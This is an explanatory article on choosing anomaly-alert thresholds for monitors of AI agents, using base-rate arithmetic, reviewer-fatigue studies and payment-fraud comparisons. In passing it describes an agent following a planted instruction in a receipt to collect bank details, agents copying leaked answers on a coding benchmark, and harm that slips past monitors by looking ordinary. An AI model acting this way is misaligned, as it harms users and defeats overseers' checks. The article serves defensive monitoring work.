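# Setting anomaly alert thresholds for AI agents with short behavioural histories

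## What an anomaly alert is and what it compares

Anomaly detection is the search for items in a dataset that do not fit some notion of normal behaviour. For decades, banks have used it to find stolen cards and security teams have used it to find break-ins. Software companies now apply it to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools, such as reading files, calling services or running commands. A session is the sequence of actions an agent takes in one run on one task.

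An anomaly monitor compares new sessions with a baseline, which is a record or statistical model of normal behaviour. When the difference reaches a threshold, the monitor raises an alert and somebody looks at the session. The threshold is hard to choose for a new agent because there is little past behaviour to base it on.

### From log to alert

Suppose an agent processes expense claims. On a Thursday evening it receives a batch of claims from the sales department and works through them in 40 actions. It opens claims, reads receipts, looks up employees' records, checks amounts against the travel policy and writes payment instructions.

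The monitor receives a log in which each entry records one tool call, including the tool used, its input, its output and the time. Each entry also needs labels that tie it to an agent and a session, because without them nobody could assemble an agent's history. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises software logs, includes fields for an agent's identifier, name and description in its *Gen AI* conventions. The logging company Axiom documents a further field for the session.

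Logs vary a good deal in what else they hold. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that uses only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, because operators often cannot access an agent's prompts or internal reasoning. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that needs logs of prompts and responses and also examines the agent's reasoning traces. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) notes that another detector, MindGuard, works from attention weights, which are numbers inside the language model. Operators who cannot look inside the model therefore cannot use MindGuard.

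Before a monitor can compare a log of 40 entries with anything, it must reduce the log to features, which are numbers that describe the session. Suppose the expense monitor uses three: the number of employee records read, the number of folders touched, and, to capture the order of tool calls, the number of pairs of consecutive calls that never occurred in earlier sessions. For each feature, the baseline holds an average and a standard deviation, which measures how far sessions typically differ from the average.

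| Feature (invented figures) | Baseline average | Standard deviation | Thursday's session | Distance, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee records read | 6 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| Folders touched | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| New pairs of consecutive tool calls | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The last column adds up to an anomaly score of 7, which measures how far the session departs from the baseline. If the operator has set the threshold at 6, the monitor raises an alert. Real detectors combine their features more carefully, but they also produce a score and compare it with a threshold.

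An anomaly score is useful even before anyone sets a threshold. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009) point out in their survey *Anomaly Detection* that scores produce a ranked list, and an analyst can either read the top few entries or apply a cutoff. If a technique outputs only "normal" or "anomalous", the analyst can control this only indirectly, through the technique's settings.

The features also determine which anomalies the monitor can catch. Chandola and colleagues distinguish three types:

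- A point anomaly is a single item out of line with the rest, such as one enormous payment on a card.
- A contextual anomaly is odd only in its setting. A household that usually spends $100 a week on shopping may spend $1,000 in Christmas week without surprising anyone, but not in July.
- A collective anomaly is a group of items that are odd together, though each may be ordinary alone. For an agent, reading a bank record and sending an email might both be routine, while doing one straight after the other is not.

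Checking the order of calls also misses some mistakes. Liu and colleagues use the example of an agent that sends patients to the right hospital department. A check on order will catch the agent if it picks a department before analysing the symptoms. But if it analyses a complaint of foot pain and then picks ear, nose and throat, the check will miss the mistake, because the calls come in a familiar order and only their content is wrong. The expense monitor's three features would miss the equivalent mistake, since none of them depends on what a payment is for.

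### Four outcomes and four rates

Thursday's alert could have a harmless cause or a harmful one. The agent may have looked up 14 records because 14 people from the sales department had just returned from a conference and it had to pay them. Or one of the receipts may have contained a planted instruction to collect employees' bank details, which the agent followed. The features can be identical in both cases, and the score would then be 7 in both, because it measures only the distance from the baseline and not the reason for it.

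Call a session bad if it really needs somebody to intervene, and harmless otherwise. There are then four possible outcomes:

- a true alert, when a bad session raises an alert;
- a false alert, when a harmless session raises one;
- a miss, when a bad session raises none;
- a correct silence, when a harmless session raises none.

Security texts such as InformIT's *Intrusion Detection Overview* use the terms true positive, false positive, false negative and true negative for the same things.

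Four rates describe a monitor's performance over many sessions. The detection rate is the share of bad sessions that raise an alert, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that do. The base rate is the share of all sessions that are bad. Precision is the share of alerts that are about bad sessions.

The false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless sessions that trigger an alert, is easily confused with precision, which is the share of alerts that are correct. If harmless sessions vastly outnumber bad ones, a monitor can have a tiny false alarm rate and still produce alerts that are nearly all false. (Bayes' theorem gives the exact relation.) Liu and colleagues tested their monitor on two scenarios, the hospital and a corporate purchasing department, with 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones for each. It reached F1 scores, which combine precision with the detection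 rate, of 0.93 and 0.96. But almost a fifth of those runs are abnormal, and precision falls as bad sessions become rarer, so readers should not expect the same scores from a fleet where bad sessions are very rare.

Lowering the threshold can raise both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, and it never reduces either. It does not change the base rate of bad sessions.

A false alarm rate also needs a unit. In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, a critical review of network monitoring, Gates and Taylor (2006) describe a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 4% false alarm rate on one day of data. On later test data, with a lower threshold, the rates were 99.9% and 14%. They could not tell whether the 4% and 14% were shares of packets, sessions or something else. A session contains many packets, so 4% of packets could mean far more alerts to read than 4% of sessions.

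### Flagging the unusual and flagging the known-bad

Signature detection, by contrast, starts with a list of things people already know are bad. Gates and Taylor give the example of Snort, which matches network traffic against patterns typical of particular attacks. They argue that the weakness of this method is that nobody can write a signature for an attack until the attack exists. Hand-written rules, such as a ban on the expense agent ever opening the payroll database, are similarly limited because somebody has to think of the bad behaviour first.

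Google offers both anomaly detection and threat detection for agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reported in April 2026 that the new anomaly service would work alongside an existing threat-detection service. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview*, the older service looks for programs that threat intelligence has identified as malicious, web addresses on Google's list of unsafe sites, and reverse shells, which are connections that give an outsider a command line on the agent's machine.

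The distinction between threat detection and anomaly detection applies more clearly to individual detectors than to whole services. One of the threat detectors fires when a process that does not normally start a command shell starts one, which depends on what is normal for that process. The anomaly service includes ready-made detectors for named threats such as tool misuse.

A signature needs no record of the agent, so it works as well on the first session as on the three-hundredth. An anomaly monitor can catch misbehaviour that nobody has listed, but it needs a record of the agent's past behaviour, so it is harder to use when that record is short.

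The main attraction of anomaly detection here is that it learns only what normal behaviour looks like, so it doesn't need examples of misbehaviour. An operator could instead train a classifier on both good and bad sessions. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* mentions an earlier system that reduces each run to 16 features and detects up to 98% of failures after such training. However, Chandola and colleagues observe that labelled anomalies covering every type of misbehaviour are harder to get than labelled normal data, and *TrajAD* (2026) reports a lack of datasets that contrast normal agent runs with anomalous ones. *TrajAD* creates anomalous runs by altering correct ones, which yields plenty of examples but covers only the kinds of anomaly the researchers thought to introduce.

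### Unusual is not the same as harmful

Microsoft offers a monitor that sets a baseline for an agent's normal activity and flags the agent when it tries to access resources it does not usually use. According to Microsoft's documentation, this can mean that an attacker is trying to reach sensitive data. Giving the agent a new job can also trigger the flag. The flag feeds into a risk level of high, medium or low, and Microsoft describes a ready-made policy that automatically blocks high-risk agents. A false alert can therefore stop a working agent as well as waste a reviewer's time.

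Gates and Taylor trace the idea that unusual activity is likely to be harmful to a 1987 paper by Dorothy Denning, who proposed that breaking into a system involves using it abnormally, so abnormal use would reveal the break-in. They separate two claims that later work tended to merge, that attacks are anomalous and that anomalous activity is an attack. They doubt both for modern networks, where normal traffic varies so much that many unusual events are harmless. What counts as malicious also differs from place to place. A military site may ban peer-to-peer file sharing, while a university may consider it normal.

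This criticism seems to apply more to some agents than to others. Gates and Taylor accept that Denning may have been right about the single computer systems she had in mind. An expense agent that does one narrow job looks more like one of those systems than like the open internet, so an odd session is at least a decent reason to investigate. A general-purpose assistant that plans a holiday in one session and repairs a database in the next is much closer to the open internet.

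Harm that looks ordinary is the opposite failure, and it is worse for a monitor because it raises no alert to review. If the expense agent pays one forged receipt, it still reads the usual number of records in the usual order, so its anomaly score is close to zero. Gates and Taylor cite work on intruders who cause this failure deliberately by finding a detector's blind spots and then changing the attack to fit them.

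An agent's normal behaviour can itself be harmful. *Hodoscope* (2026) presents a tool that compares groups of agents and identifies behaviours more common in one group than in the others. Using it, the researchers discovered that the coding benchmark Commit0 had left old versions of the code accessible, so agents could recover the correct answers, which inflated the scores of five models. Nobody had written a rule against this, which is a reason to look for unusual behaviour. But if an agent copied answers in most of its sessions, copying would be part of its baseline, and comparing the agent with its own past would not reveal the problem. Whether the behaviour is detected therefore depends on what the agent is compared with.

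### A fleet of 400 agents

The expense agent belongs to an invented company that runs a fleet of 400 agents. Each agent completes 25 sessions a day, for a fleet total of 10,000, and each session contains 40 actions. The company replaces or updates every agent after 14 days, or 350 sessions. One session in 10,000 needs intervention, or about one a day. The company's reviewers can properly examine 40 alerts a day, which is their review budget.

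To get 40 alerts from 10,000 sessions, the company has to set the threshold at a score that only about one session in 250 reaches. After two days of work, the expense agent has a record of 50 sessions. The highest score among them gives a rough idea of the score that one session in 50 reaches, but hardly any idea of the score that one in 250 reaches. The company would have to wait ten days before it could expect the agent to have produced one session that extreme, and it replaces the agent after 14 days.

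An agent's history contains even less data on bad sessions, which the threshold is meant to catch. If bad sessions are spread evenly across the fleet, a given agent has about a 3.4% chance of having even one in its lifetime. The fleet as a whole produces plenty of data, at 10,000 sessions a day, but those sessions come from 400 agents that may do quite different work.

Researchers face the same shortage. *AgentDojo*, a set of test tasks for agents under attack, produces runs of only three to five tool calls. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) judges these too short for modelling behaviour, so it joins 20 to 30 tasks into sessions of about 51 calls. Its detector starts scoring only at the twentieth event, so it was active on 61% of events in these long sessions and 10% in a trial with sessions of about 20 calls. In the invented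 fleet, it would leave the first 19 of every 40 actions unscored.

They also gave each simulated user 24 training sessions, about as many as one of the company's agents produces in a day, and measured detection at a false alarm rate of 5% of events. That rate is reasonable for comparing detectors in a laboratory, but if it applied to every action in the invented fleet, which takes 400,000 actions a day, it would produce about 20,000 false alarms daily.

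## Working out how many false alarms can be afforded

To avoid 20,000 false alarms a day, the hypothetical company has to start from the 40 alerts its reviewers can read. It expects about one bad session a day. If it also guesses its detection rate, it can calculate the highest false alarm rate its reviewers can handle and the share of alerts that will be real. That share is very small, so the company also has to ask whether the alerts are worth reading and whether reviewers will keep reading them.

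### Bayes' theorem for alerts

Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate. If the fleet runs N sessions in a day, N × b of them are bad, and these raise N × b × d true alerts. The other N × (1 − b) sessions are harmless, and they raise N × (1 − b) × f false alerts. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives the precision, and N cancels:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

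This is Bayes' theorem applied to alerts. It converts the probability of an alert given a bad session, which a test of the monitor can measure, into the probability of a bad session given an alert, which a reviewer wants to know.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, introduces Bayes' theorem with a medical test. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Out of a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive. But 9,999 healthy people also test positive, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease. Most people guess far higher because they think about the test's accuracy and forget how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

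The fleet has the same base rate as the disease, so a monitor as accurate as the medical test would raise about 101 alerts a day, of which one would be real.

When bad sessions are this rare, 1 − b is close enough to 1 to ignore, so the ratio of true alerts to false ones is roughly b × d to f. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate has to be about b × d, which is smaller than the base rate.

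### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers wrote 1,000,000 audit records a day, each logging one thing a computer did. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. That makes 20 intrusive records in 1,000,000, or a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

At a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that catches every intrusion produces two true alerts for each false one, so its precision is about 66%. A detector that catches only 70% of intrusions produces 1.4 true alerts for each false one, so its precision is about 58%. Missing 30% of intrusions therefore lowers precision by only about eight percentage points.

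Axelsson grouped the day's records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means one false alarm a day. A rate of 1 in 1,000 means 100 a day. Only about 2% of alarms would then be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion, and Axelsson thought that people would stop caring about them. He concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance.

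These results depend on Axelsson's assumptions. He took ten records per intrusion from an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in one operating system's logs. But he had little data on how often intrusions happen, so he chose two a day, which did not seem unreasonable to him. He calls his probabilities subjective and asks for measurements to replace them.

Axelsson wanted no more than about half of a monitor's alerts to be false. Nobody had run experiments on this with security staff, so he relied on research into plant control, in settings such as nuclear power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. He took that research to show that most operators will have completely lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. The same may be true of security staff reading logs, but the plant studies could not establish that.

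Axelsson also describes this limit as a "50% false alarm rate", although elsewhere he uses the term for the share of harmless events that raise an alarm. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, collects papers that variously define the false alarm rate as the share of harmless events flagged, the share of alarms that are false, the share of attacks missed, or the average of two different error rates. Suppose a vendor offers the company a monitor with a 2% false alarm rate. The company should ask how the vendor calculates it, because 2% of harmless sessions would mean 200 false alerts a day, while 2% of alerts would mean a very high precision of 98%.

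### Two targets for the fleet

Forty alerts are 0.4% of the fleet's 10,000 daily sessions. Nearly all sessions are harmless, so the highest false alarm rate the reviewers can handle is also about 0.4%. Suppose the monitor detects 80% of bad sessions at that rate. It then raises 0.8 true alerts and about 40 false ones a day. Its precision is about 2%, so reviewers read about 50 alerts for each bad session they find.

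Suppose the company instead adopts Axelsson's standard and wants half its alerts to be real. With 0.8 true alerts a day, it can allow only 0.8 false ones. That is a false alarm rate of about 0.008%, or one harmless session in 12,500, which is 50 times stricter than 0.4%.

The higher threshold would probably lower the 80% detection rate. If detection fell to 40%, the company would need a false alarm rate of 0.004% to keep precision at 50%. It would then miss three bad sessions every five days instead of one, and its reviewers would have less than one alert a day to read.

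It is also unclear whether any monitor can reach a false alarm rate of 0.008%. The anomaly detectors that Axelsson reviewed had rates at least ten times higher than his target of 0.001%. Two decades later, Erbacher found that most published rates were still around 1%, with rare exceptions at 0.1%. These figures come from network monitoring, and an agent with one narrow job may be easier to model than a network. Still, they suggest that 0.4% is an ambitious but realistic target, while 0.008% would be lower than almost any rate in Erbacher's review.

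### Sessions or actions

The company could score each of the fleet's 400,000 daily actions separately instead of scoring each session as a whole. Suppose the day's one bad session contains four bad actions. The base rate then falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, although the agents are behaving as before.

| Invented fleet, 80% detection | Scoring sessions | Scoring actions |
|---|---|---|
| Items scored a day | 10,000 | 400,000 |
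| Bad items a day | 1 | 4 |
| False alerts a day at a 0.4% false alarm rate | 40 | 1,600 |
| Precision at that rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| False alarm rate that gives 40 false alerts a day | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| False alarm rate needed for 50% precision | 0.008% | 0.0008% |

So a false alarm rate of 0.4% is acceptable for sessions but far too high for actions. This comparison slightly understates the value of scoring actions, because a monitor that does so has four chances to catch the bad session. If those chances were independent, the monitor would need to catch only a third of bad actions to catch 80% of bad sessions.

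However, the monitor also has 40 chances to raise a false alert in each harmless session. With a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, and if actions are again treated as independent, about 15% of harmless sessions, or nearly 1,500 a day, would raise at least one. Real actions are not independent, since an unusual task can make a whole run of actions look odd, so the false alerts would probably bunch together in fewer sessions. The company can measure this bunching only by counting false alerts in its own logs.

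Axelsson admits that he avoided this problem by fixing his unit at ten records. Erbacher shows how serious it can be. In his example, a network receives 2.5 terabytes a day, and its detector wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, the small chunks in which data travels. Because the network carries so many packets, even this low rate produces about 440,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can check 12 alerts an hour, so the network would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift.

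### When a false alert is worth its cost

A monitor with a precision of 2% can still be useful, because how often a monitor is right is a poor measure of its value. Being right about a harmless session is worth almost nothing, while catching an attack is worth the cost of the attack, for which Erbacher uses an average of $3.92 million. Erbacher makes this argument against accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly. A monitor that never raised an alert would classify 99.99% of the fleet's sessions correctly but catch no attacks.

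The company can compare the costs directly. Let p be the probability that a session is bad, given its score. Let L be the loss that a review would avert if the session is bad, and let C be the cost of the review. The company should raise an alert when:

p × L > C

Suppose that a 15-minute review costs $20 and that catching a bad session averts a loss of $5,000 (both dollar figures are invented). An alert is worth reviewing if the chance that the session is bad is above $20 / $5,000, or 0.4%. At 2% precision, reviewing an alert averts an average of $100 in expected losses. Forty reviews a day cost $800 and avert about $4,000 in losses, so the monitor pays for itself even though 98% of its alerts are false alarms.

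The threshold should depend on how likely the alerts just above it are to be real. The average across all alerts can overstate this, because alerts with high scores are more likely to be real. The table below divides the alerts by rank.

| Alerts in order of score (invented figures) | Bad sessions among them a day | Share that are bad | Expected loss averted per alert | Cost of a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
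| 1 to 10 | 0.6 | 6% | $300 | $20 |
| 11 to 40 | 0.2 | 0.7% | $33 | $20 |
| 41 to 80 | 0.04 | 0.1% | $5 | $20 |

The top 40 alerts contain the 0.8 bad sessions that the monitor detects at its current threshold. Reading the alerts ranked 11 to 40 saves only slightly more than it costs. If the company hired a second team to read another 40, it would spend $800 a day to avert $200 in losses.

Ranking also helps when more alerts arrive than analysts can review. A fixed threshold gives 40 alerts a day only on average. Even if false alerts arrived independently, more than 50 would arrive on about one day in 20, and a change that affected many agents at once could produce hundreds. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, recommend that analysts review alerts in descending order of risk until their time runs out, much as card-fraud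 teams rank transactions to fit their review capacity. In one company network that Uetz and colleagues studied, six rules in a single security tool produced 15,060 alerts in a week.

Uetz and colleagues tested ways of ranking alerts on eight datasets. Their best combination had an average AUROC of 0.92, against 0.72 for ranking by the severity level that each rule's author had assigned. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.92 is good, but the top of the list can still be mostly false alerts. If there are thousands of false alerts, 8% of them can rank above a single true one. Reviewers can still use the cost rule with a ranked list to decide where to stop on a quiet day.

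L is the loss that a review averts, which may be much less than the loss that a bad session causes. If the expense agent's payments leave the bank at midnight and a reviewer reads the alert at nine the next morning, the review may avert very little. C should include the cost of everything an alert triggers. Suppose each alert automatically blocks the agent, which costs $180 in delayed work on top of the $20 review. At $200 an alert, blocking is worthwhile for the top ten alerts but not for the other 30, so a precision of 2% can justify a review without justifying a block.

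### Whether reviewers keep paying attention

The calculation so far assumes that a reviewer who opens a true alert will recognise it. If reviewers recognise only a share r of the true alerts they read, the company should raise an alert when p × r × L > C. For the average alert in the invented fleet, reviewing is still worth the cost as long as r is above 20%. For the alerts ranked 11 to 40, r has to be above 60%. If long runs of false alerts wear reviewers down, these lower-ranked alerts will be the first that are no longer worth reviewing.

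When attackers broke into the American retailer Target in 2013, a newly installed tool detected their malware. Target's security team in Bangalore passed the alert to the team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) retell the story in *99% False Positives* and suggest that staff may have been sceptical of the alert. That is plausible, but one breach cannot show how often scepticism leads staff to ignore real alerts.

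Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that review security alerts, and interviewed 21 people from seven such centres. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the paper's title is one interviewee's estimate, not a measurement: "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". One survey respondent put the share of real threats at one alert in 100, and another at 50 in 200.

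The analysts interviewed also distinguished alarms raised in error from "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detects what it was looking for but the activity has a legitimate explanation. One analyst said most alarms are benign triggers. Another had a customer that sells drop tables, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command for deleting part of a database.

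An anomaly monitor for agents is likely to produce many benign alerts, such as the expense agent's alert if the conference explains it. Raising the threshold would suppress that alert, but it would also suppress the alert about stolen bank details, which has the same score. Giving the reviewer the list of conference trips would lower C instead, because the reviewer could resolve the alert in seconds.

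Some complaints in the interviews suggest that all these false alarms made the analysts less attentive. One analyst said he could not have much respect for tools that do not explain their alarms. But Alahmadi and colleagues did not measure attention, they recruited participants through their own contacts, and most of the centres were in the UK. They also cite an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues, in which analysts did not regard false positives as a significant problem.

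The few experiments on this provide better evidence. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, recruited 52 volunteers through a university and analysed results from 51. Each played a junior analyst and judged alarms about impossible travel, such as logins from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. Of the 50 alarms, 25 were false for one group and 43 for the other.

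The group with more false alarms took 40% longer. Its median precision, meaning the share of alarms escalated to a senior analyst that were real, was 33%, compared with 80% in the other group. The detection rate did not differ significantly, with medians of 86% and 83%.

Much of the fall in precision again follows from Bayes' theorem. The medians imply that participants in the 50% group escalated about a fifth of the false alarms they saw. The same rate gives five escalations from 25 false alarms and about nine from 43. Someone who escalates nine false alarms and six of the seven true ones has a precision of 40%, even if they are no more tired or careless than the 50% group. The observed precision of 33% is not much lower, and the two groups judged almost the same share of all alarms correctly.

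The experiment is too small and too short to show that false alarms take up reviewers' time without making them less vigilant. Average detection was 78% in the group with fewer false alarms and 69% in the other, so there may be a real drop that 51 people were too few to establish. Every participant finished within an hour, whereas the fleet's reviewers would read alerts every working day. Also, 98% of the fleet's alerts would be false, well above the 86% that Layman and Roden tested.

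Results at that extreme are more worrying. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, had participants handle emails of which 20%, 5% or 1% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Layman and Roden suggest that detection may suffer only when true alarms are very rare, which would reconcile the two experiments. It would also put the fleet, at 2% precision, in the range where detection suffers.

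By contrast, Roden, Layman and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, raise the possibility that analysts grow comfortable with many false alarms, because seeing so much normal activity makes abnormal activity stand out. This belief is drawn partly from personal experience and is not a sound basis for setting a threshold.

More recent work has not settled the question. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of cases correctly but could rarely justify their decisions correctly. *SIR-Bench* (2026) puts the typical analyst's detection rate at 85% to 90% under time pressure, but cites only unspecified operational data. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal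 Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) outlines a controlled study with 40 participants but leaves it for future work.

A reviewer detection rate of around 85% therefore seems a fair starting assumption for short periods of work. At that rate, even the alerts ranked 11 to 40 are worth reviewing, since each $20 review averts about $28 in losses. Nobody has shown that the rate holds after months of reviewing alerts that are 98% false. The company would do well to watch for a decline, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) proposes useful measures, including the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision and the fall in an analyst's accuracy over a shift. Undecided alerts are easy to count, but to measure accuracy the company needs some alerts whose correct answer it already knows.

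### When nobody knows the base rate

The example assumes that one in 10,000 of the invented company's sessions is bad. A real company with a new fleet would have to guess this rate, as Axelsson did, so it should try a range of rates and see which of its decisions change. The table assumes 80% detection and the same $5,000 loss as before.

| Assumed base rate | Bad sessions a day | Precision at a 0.4% false alarm rate | Expected loss averted per alert | False alarm rate needed for 50% precision |
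|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 17% | $830 | 0.08% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2% | $100 | 0.008% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.2% | $10 | 0.0008% |

The false alarm rate required for 50% precision changes by a factor of 100 between the top row and the bottom, so a company that doesn't know its base rate cannot sensibly aim for that precision. The 0.4% target is much less sensitive to the base rate because it depends on the number of reviewers. At that rate, the monitor raises between 40 and 48 alerts a day across the range of base rates.

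The base rate does affect whether those alerts are worth reading. At $20 per review, reading them is worth the cost in the top two rows but loses money in the bottom one. The break-even base rate is about one in 50,000. A company that is confident its base rate is higher can review the alerts without knowing the exact figure.

Reviewing alerts will also narrow the range. Over 14 days, the company would expect about 112, 11 or 1 true alerts at the three base rates, and it should be able to tell these apart. But the number of true alerts depends on both the base rate and the detection rate. If reviewers find one true alert in two weeks, bad sessions may be very rare, or they may be ten times more common and the monitor may be catching 8% of them instead of 80%.

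Checking a random sample of sessions that raised no alert could distinguish these cases, but it would take far too long. If one session in 10,000 is bad and the monitor catches only 8% of bad sessions, a reviewer who checked ten sessions without alerts each day would need about three years, on average, to find a bad one.

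## How payment-fraud teams set their thresholds

Card issuers, the banks that supply payment cards, look for bad events about as rare as those in the invented fleet, but they know their base rate much better because customers report payments they did not make. They can also respond to a suspicious score in other ways than sending it to a reviewer, so they need several thresholds, while the fleet has one.

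### From score to decision

Suppose somebody uses a card to pay €180 at an online electronics shop (the payment and its costs are invented). The card's issuer receives the amount, the shop, the time and perhaps details of the device. Its software compares these with the customer's past spending and with known frauds, and estimates the probability p that the payment is fraudulent. The issuer must then quickly approve the payment, decline it, or ask the customer to confirm it in a banking app.

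If the issuer approves a fraud, €180 is lost. Suppose that asking a genuine customer to confirm costs €1 on average, because a few people give up on the purchase, and that asking stops 90% of frauds. Declining stops every fraud but costs €20 in lost fees and goodwill when the customer is genuine. The expected costs in euros are:

approve: 180 × p

confirm: 1 × (1 − p) + 18 × p

decline: 20 × (1 − p)

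Approving is cheapest when p is below about 0.6%, asking is cheapest between there and about 51%, and declining is cheapest above that. With three possible actions, the cost rule therefore sets two thresholds on the same score.

If the issuer could not ask, it would have a single threshold at 10%. It would approve payments between 0.6% and 10% unchecked and turn away many genuine customers between 10% and 51%. Asking is a cheap intermediate step that lets the issuer act on weaker evidence and refuse fewer people.

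The thresholds depend on the size of the payment. For a €20 payment, with the other costs unchanged, asking would be worthwhile only above about 5%.

Investigators are a further option, and a false alarm costs something different again when it reaches them.

| Response | Cost if the payment is genuine | Weakness if the payment is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the customer to confirm | A delay and some abandoned purchases | A criminal may trick the customer into confirming |
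| Decline | A lost sale and an annoyed customer | None for this payment, but the criminal may try again |
| Send to an investigator | Staff time, and another alert that nobody reads | The money may already have gone |

As in the fleet, investigators can examine only a limited number of cases, so the issuer ranks them. An investigator who calls the customer an hour later may not recover the €180, but blocking the card prevents further fraud on it.

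### How common payment fraud is

In 2024, criminals made about 17 million fraudulent payments with cards from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), according to the latest joint report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*. There were about 111 billion card payments in all, so roughly one in 6,500 was fraudulent, about one and a half times the fleet's base rate.

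| Type of payment, 2024 | Fraud rate by number | Fraud rate by value |
|---|---|---|
| All card payments | 0.015% | 0.033% |
| Remote card payments, such as online purchases | 0.068% | 0.091% |
| Card payments in person | 0.003% | 0.007% |
| Credit transfers | 0.002% | 0.001% |

Remote card payments are 22 times as likely to be fraudulent as in-person payments. A detector that caught 80% of frauds at a false alarm rate of 0.4% would have a precision of about 12% on remote payments and 0.6% on in-person payments. An issuer that used one threshold for both would spend most of its investigators' time on alerts about in-person payments, which are rarely fraudulent.

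These rates count only payments that went through, not attempts that issuers blocked, so fraud is probably more common among the payments a detector has to score.

Newer figures are similar. Fraud made up 0.016% of euro area card payments by number in the first half of 2025, according to Central Bank of Cyprus data reported in Cyprus Mail's *Fraudsters target high-value credit transfers in Cyprus as losses double* (2026). In the second half, the euro area had about nine million fraudulent payments of all kinds, roughly as many as a year earlier, but their value rose 8% to €1.9 billion, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026).

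Who loses the money also matters. The EBA and ECB found that customers bore 38% of card-fraud losses in 2024 and about 85% of losses from fraudulent credit transfers. If the issuer in the example ignored the customers' 38%, it would ask for confirmation only above about 1% instead of 0.6%, which would suit the issuer but leave customers with too much risk.

### The EU rule on skipping confirmation

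EU law does not leave this threshold entirely to the provider. By default, a provider must apply strong customer authentication to electronic payments, which means checking at least two independent things, such as a password the customer knows and a phone the customer holds. There are several exemptions. The one that depends on a risk score is called transaction risk analysis, and Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets three conditions for using it on a remote payment:

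- The provider's own fraud rate for that type of payment is at or below a reference rate.
- The payment is no larger than the limit that goes with that reference rate.
- A real-time check has found no warning sign, such as abnormal spending, an unusual device, malware or a known fraud scenario.

The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2017) contains the reference rates.

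| Largest payment the provider may exempt | Highest fraud rate for remote card payments | Highest fraud rate for remote credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The provider divides the value of its fraudulent remote payments of a given type by the value of all its remote payments of that type over a rolling 90 days. The regulation's chapter *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* requires it to include both authenticated and exempted payments, and to count a fraud even if it later recovers the money.

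Suppose a provider handles €100 million of remote card payments in 90 days, of which €55,000 is fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.055%, so it may exempt payments of up to €250. Another €5,000 of fraud would bring it to the limit for that tier. If it raises its threshold and asks fewer customers to confirm, it will save them trouble but let through more fraud, using up some of that €5,000. The rule limits the harm that gets through, unlike the fleet's review budget, which limits false alarms.

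*psd2 risk and reward* (2017), a blog post about the draft rule by the consultancy Consult Hyperion, explains that a provider loses the exemption after exceeding the permitted fraud rate for two consecutive quarters. It also points out a weakness of measuring fraud by value: a provider could have many small frauds and still qualify. One fraud of €400 counts as much as 20 frauds of €20.

A provider with the average remote card fraud rate of 0.091% would qualify only for the €100 tier. Rates vary between providers, and the EBA has confirmed that each may rely on its own rate, regardless of the rates of the other providers involved in the payment. The average fraud rate for credit transfers is well below even the strictest reference rate, yet providers rarely use this exemption for them. The EBA and ECB suggest that providers may be putting security ahead of convenience.

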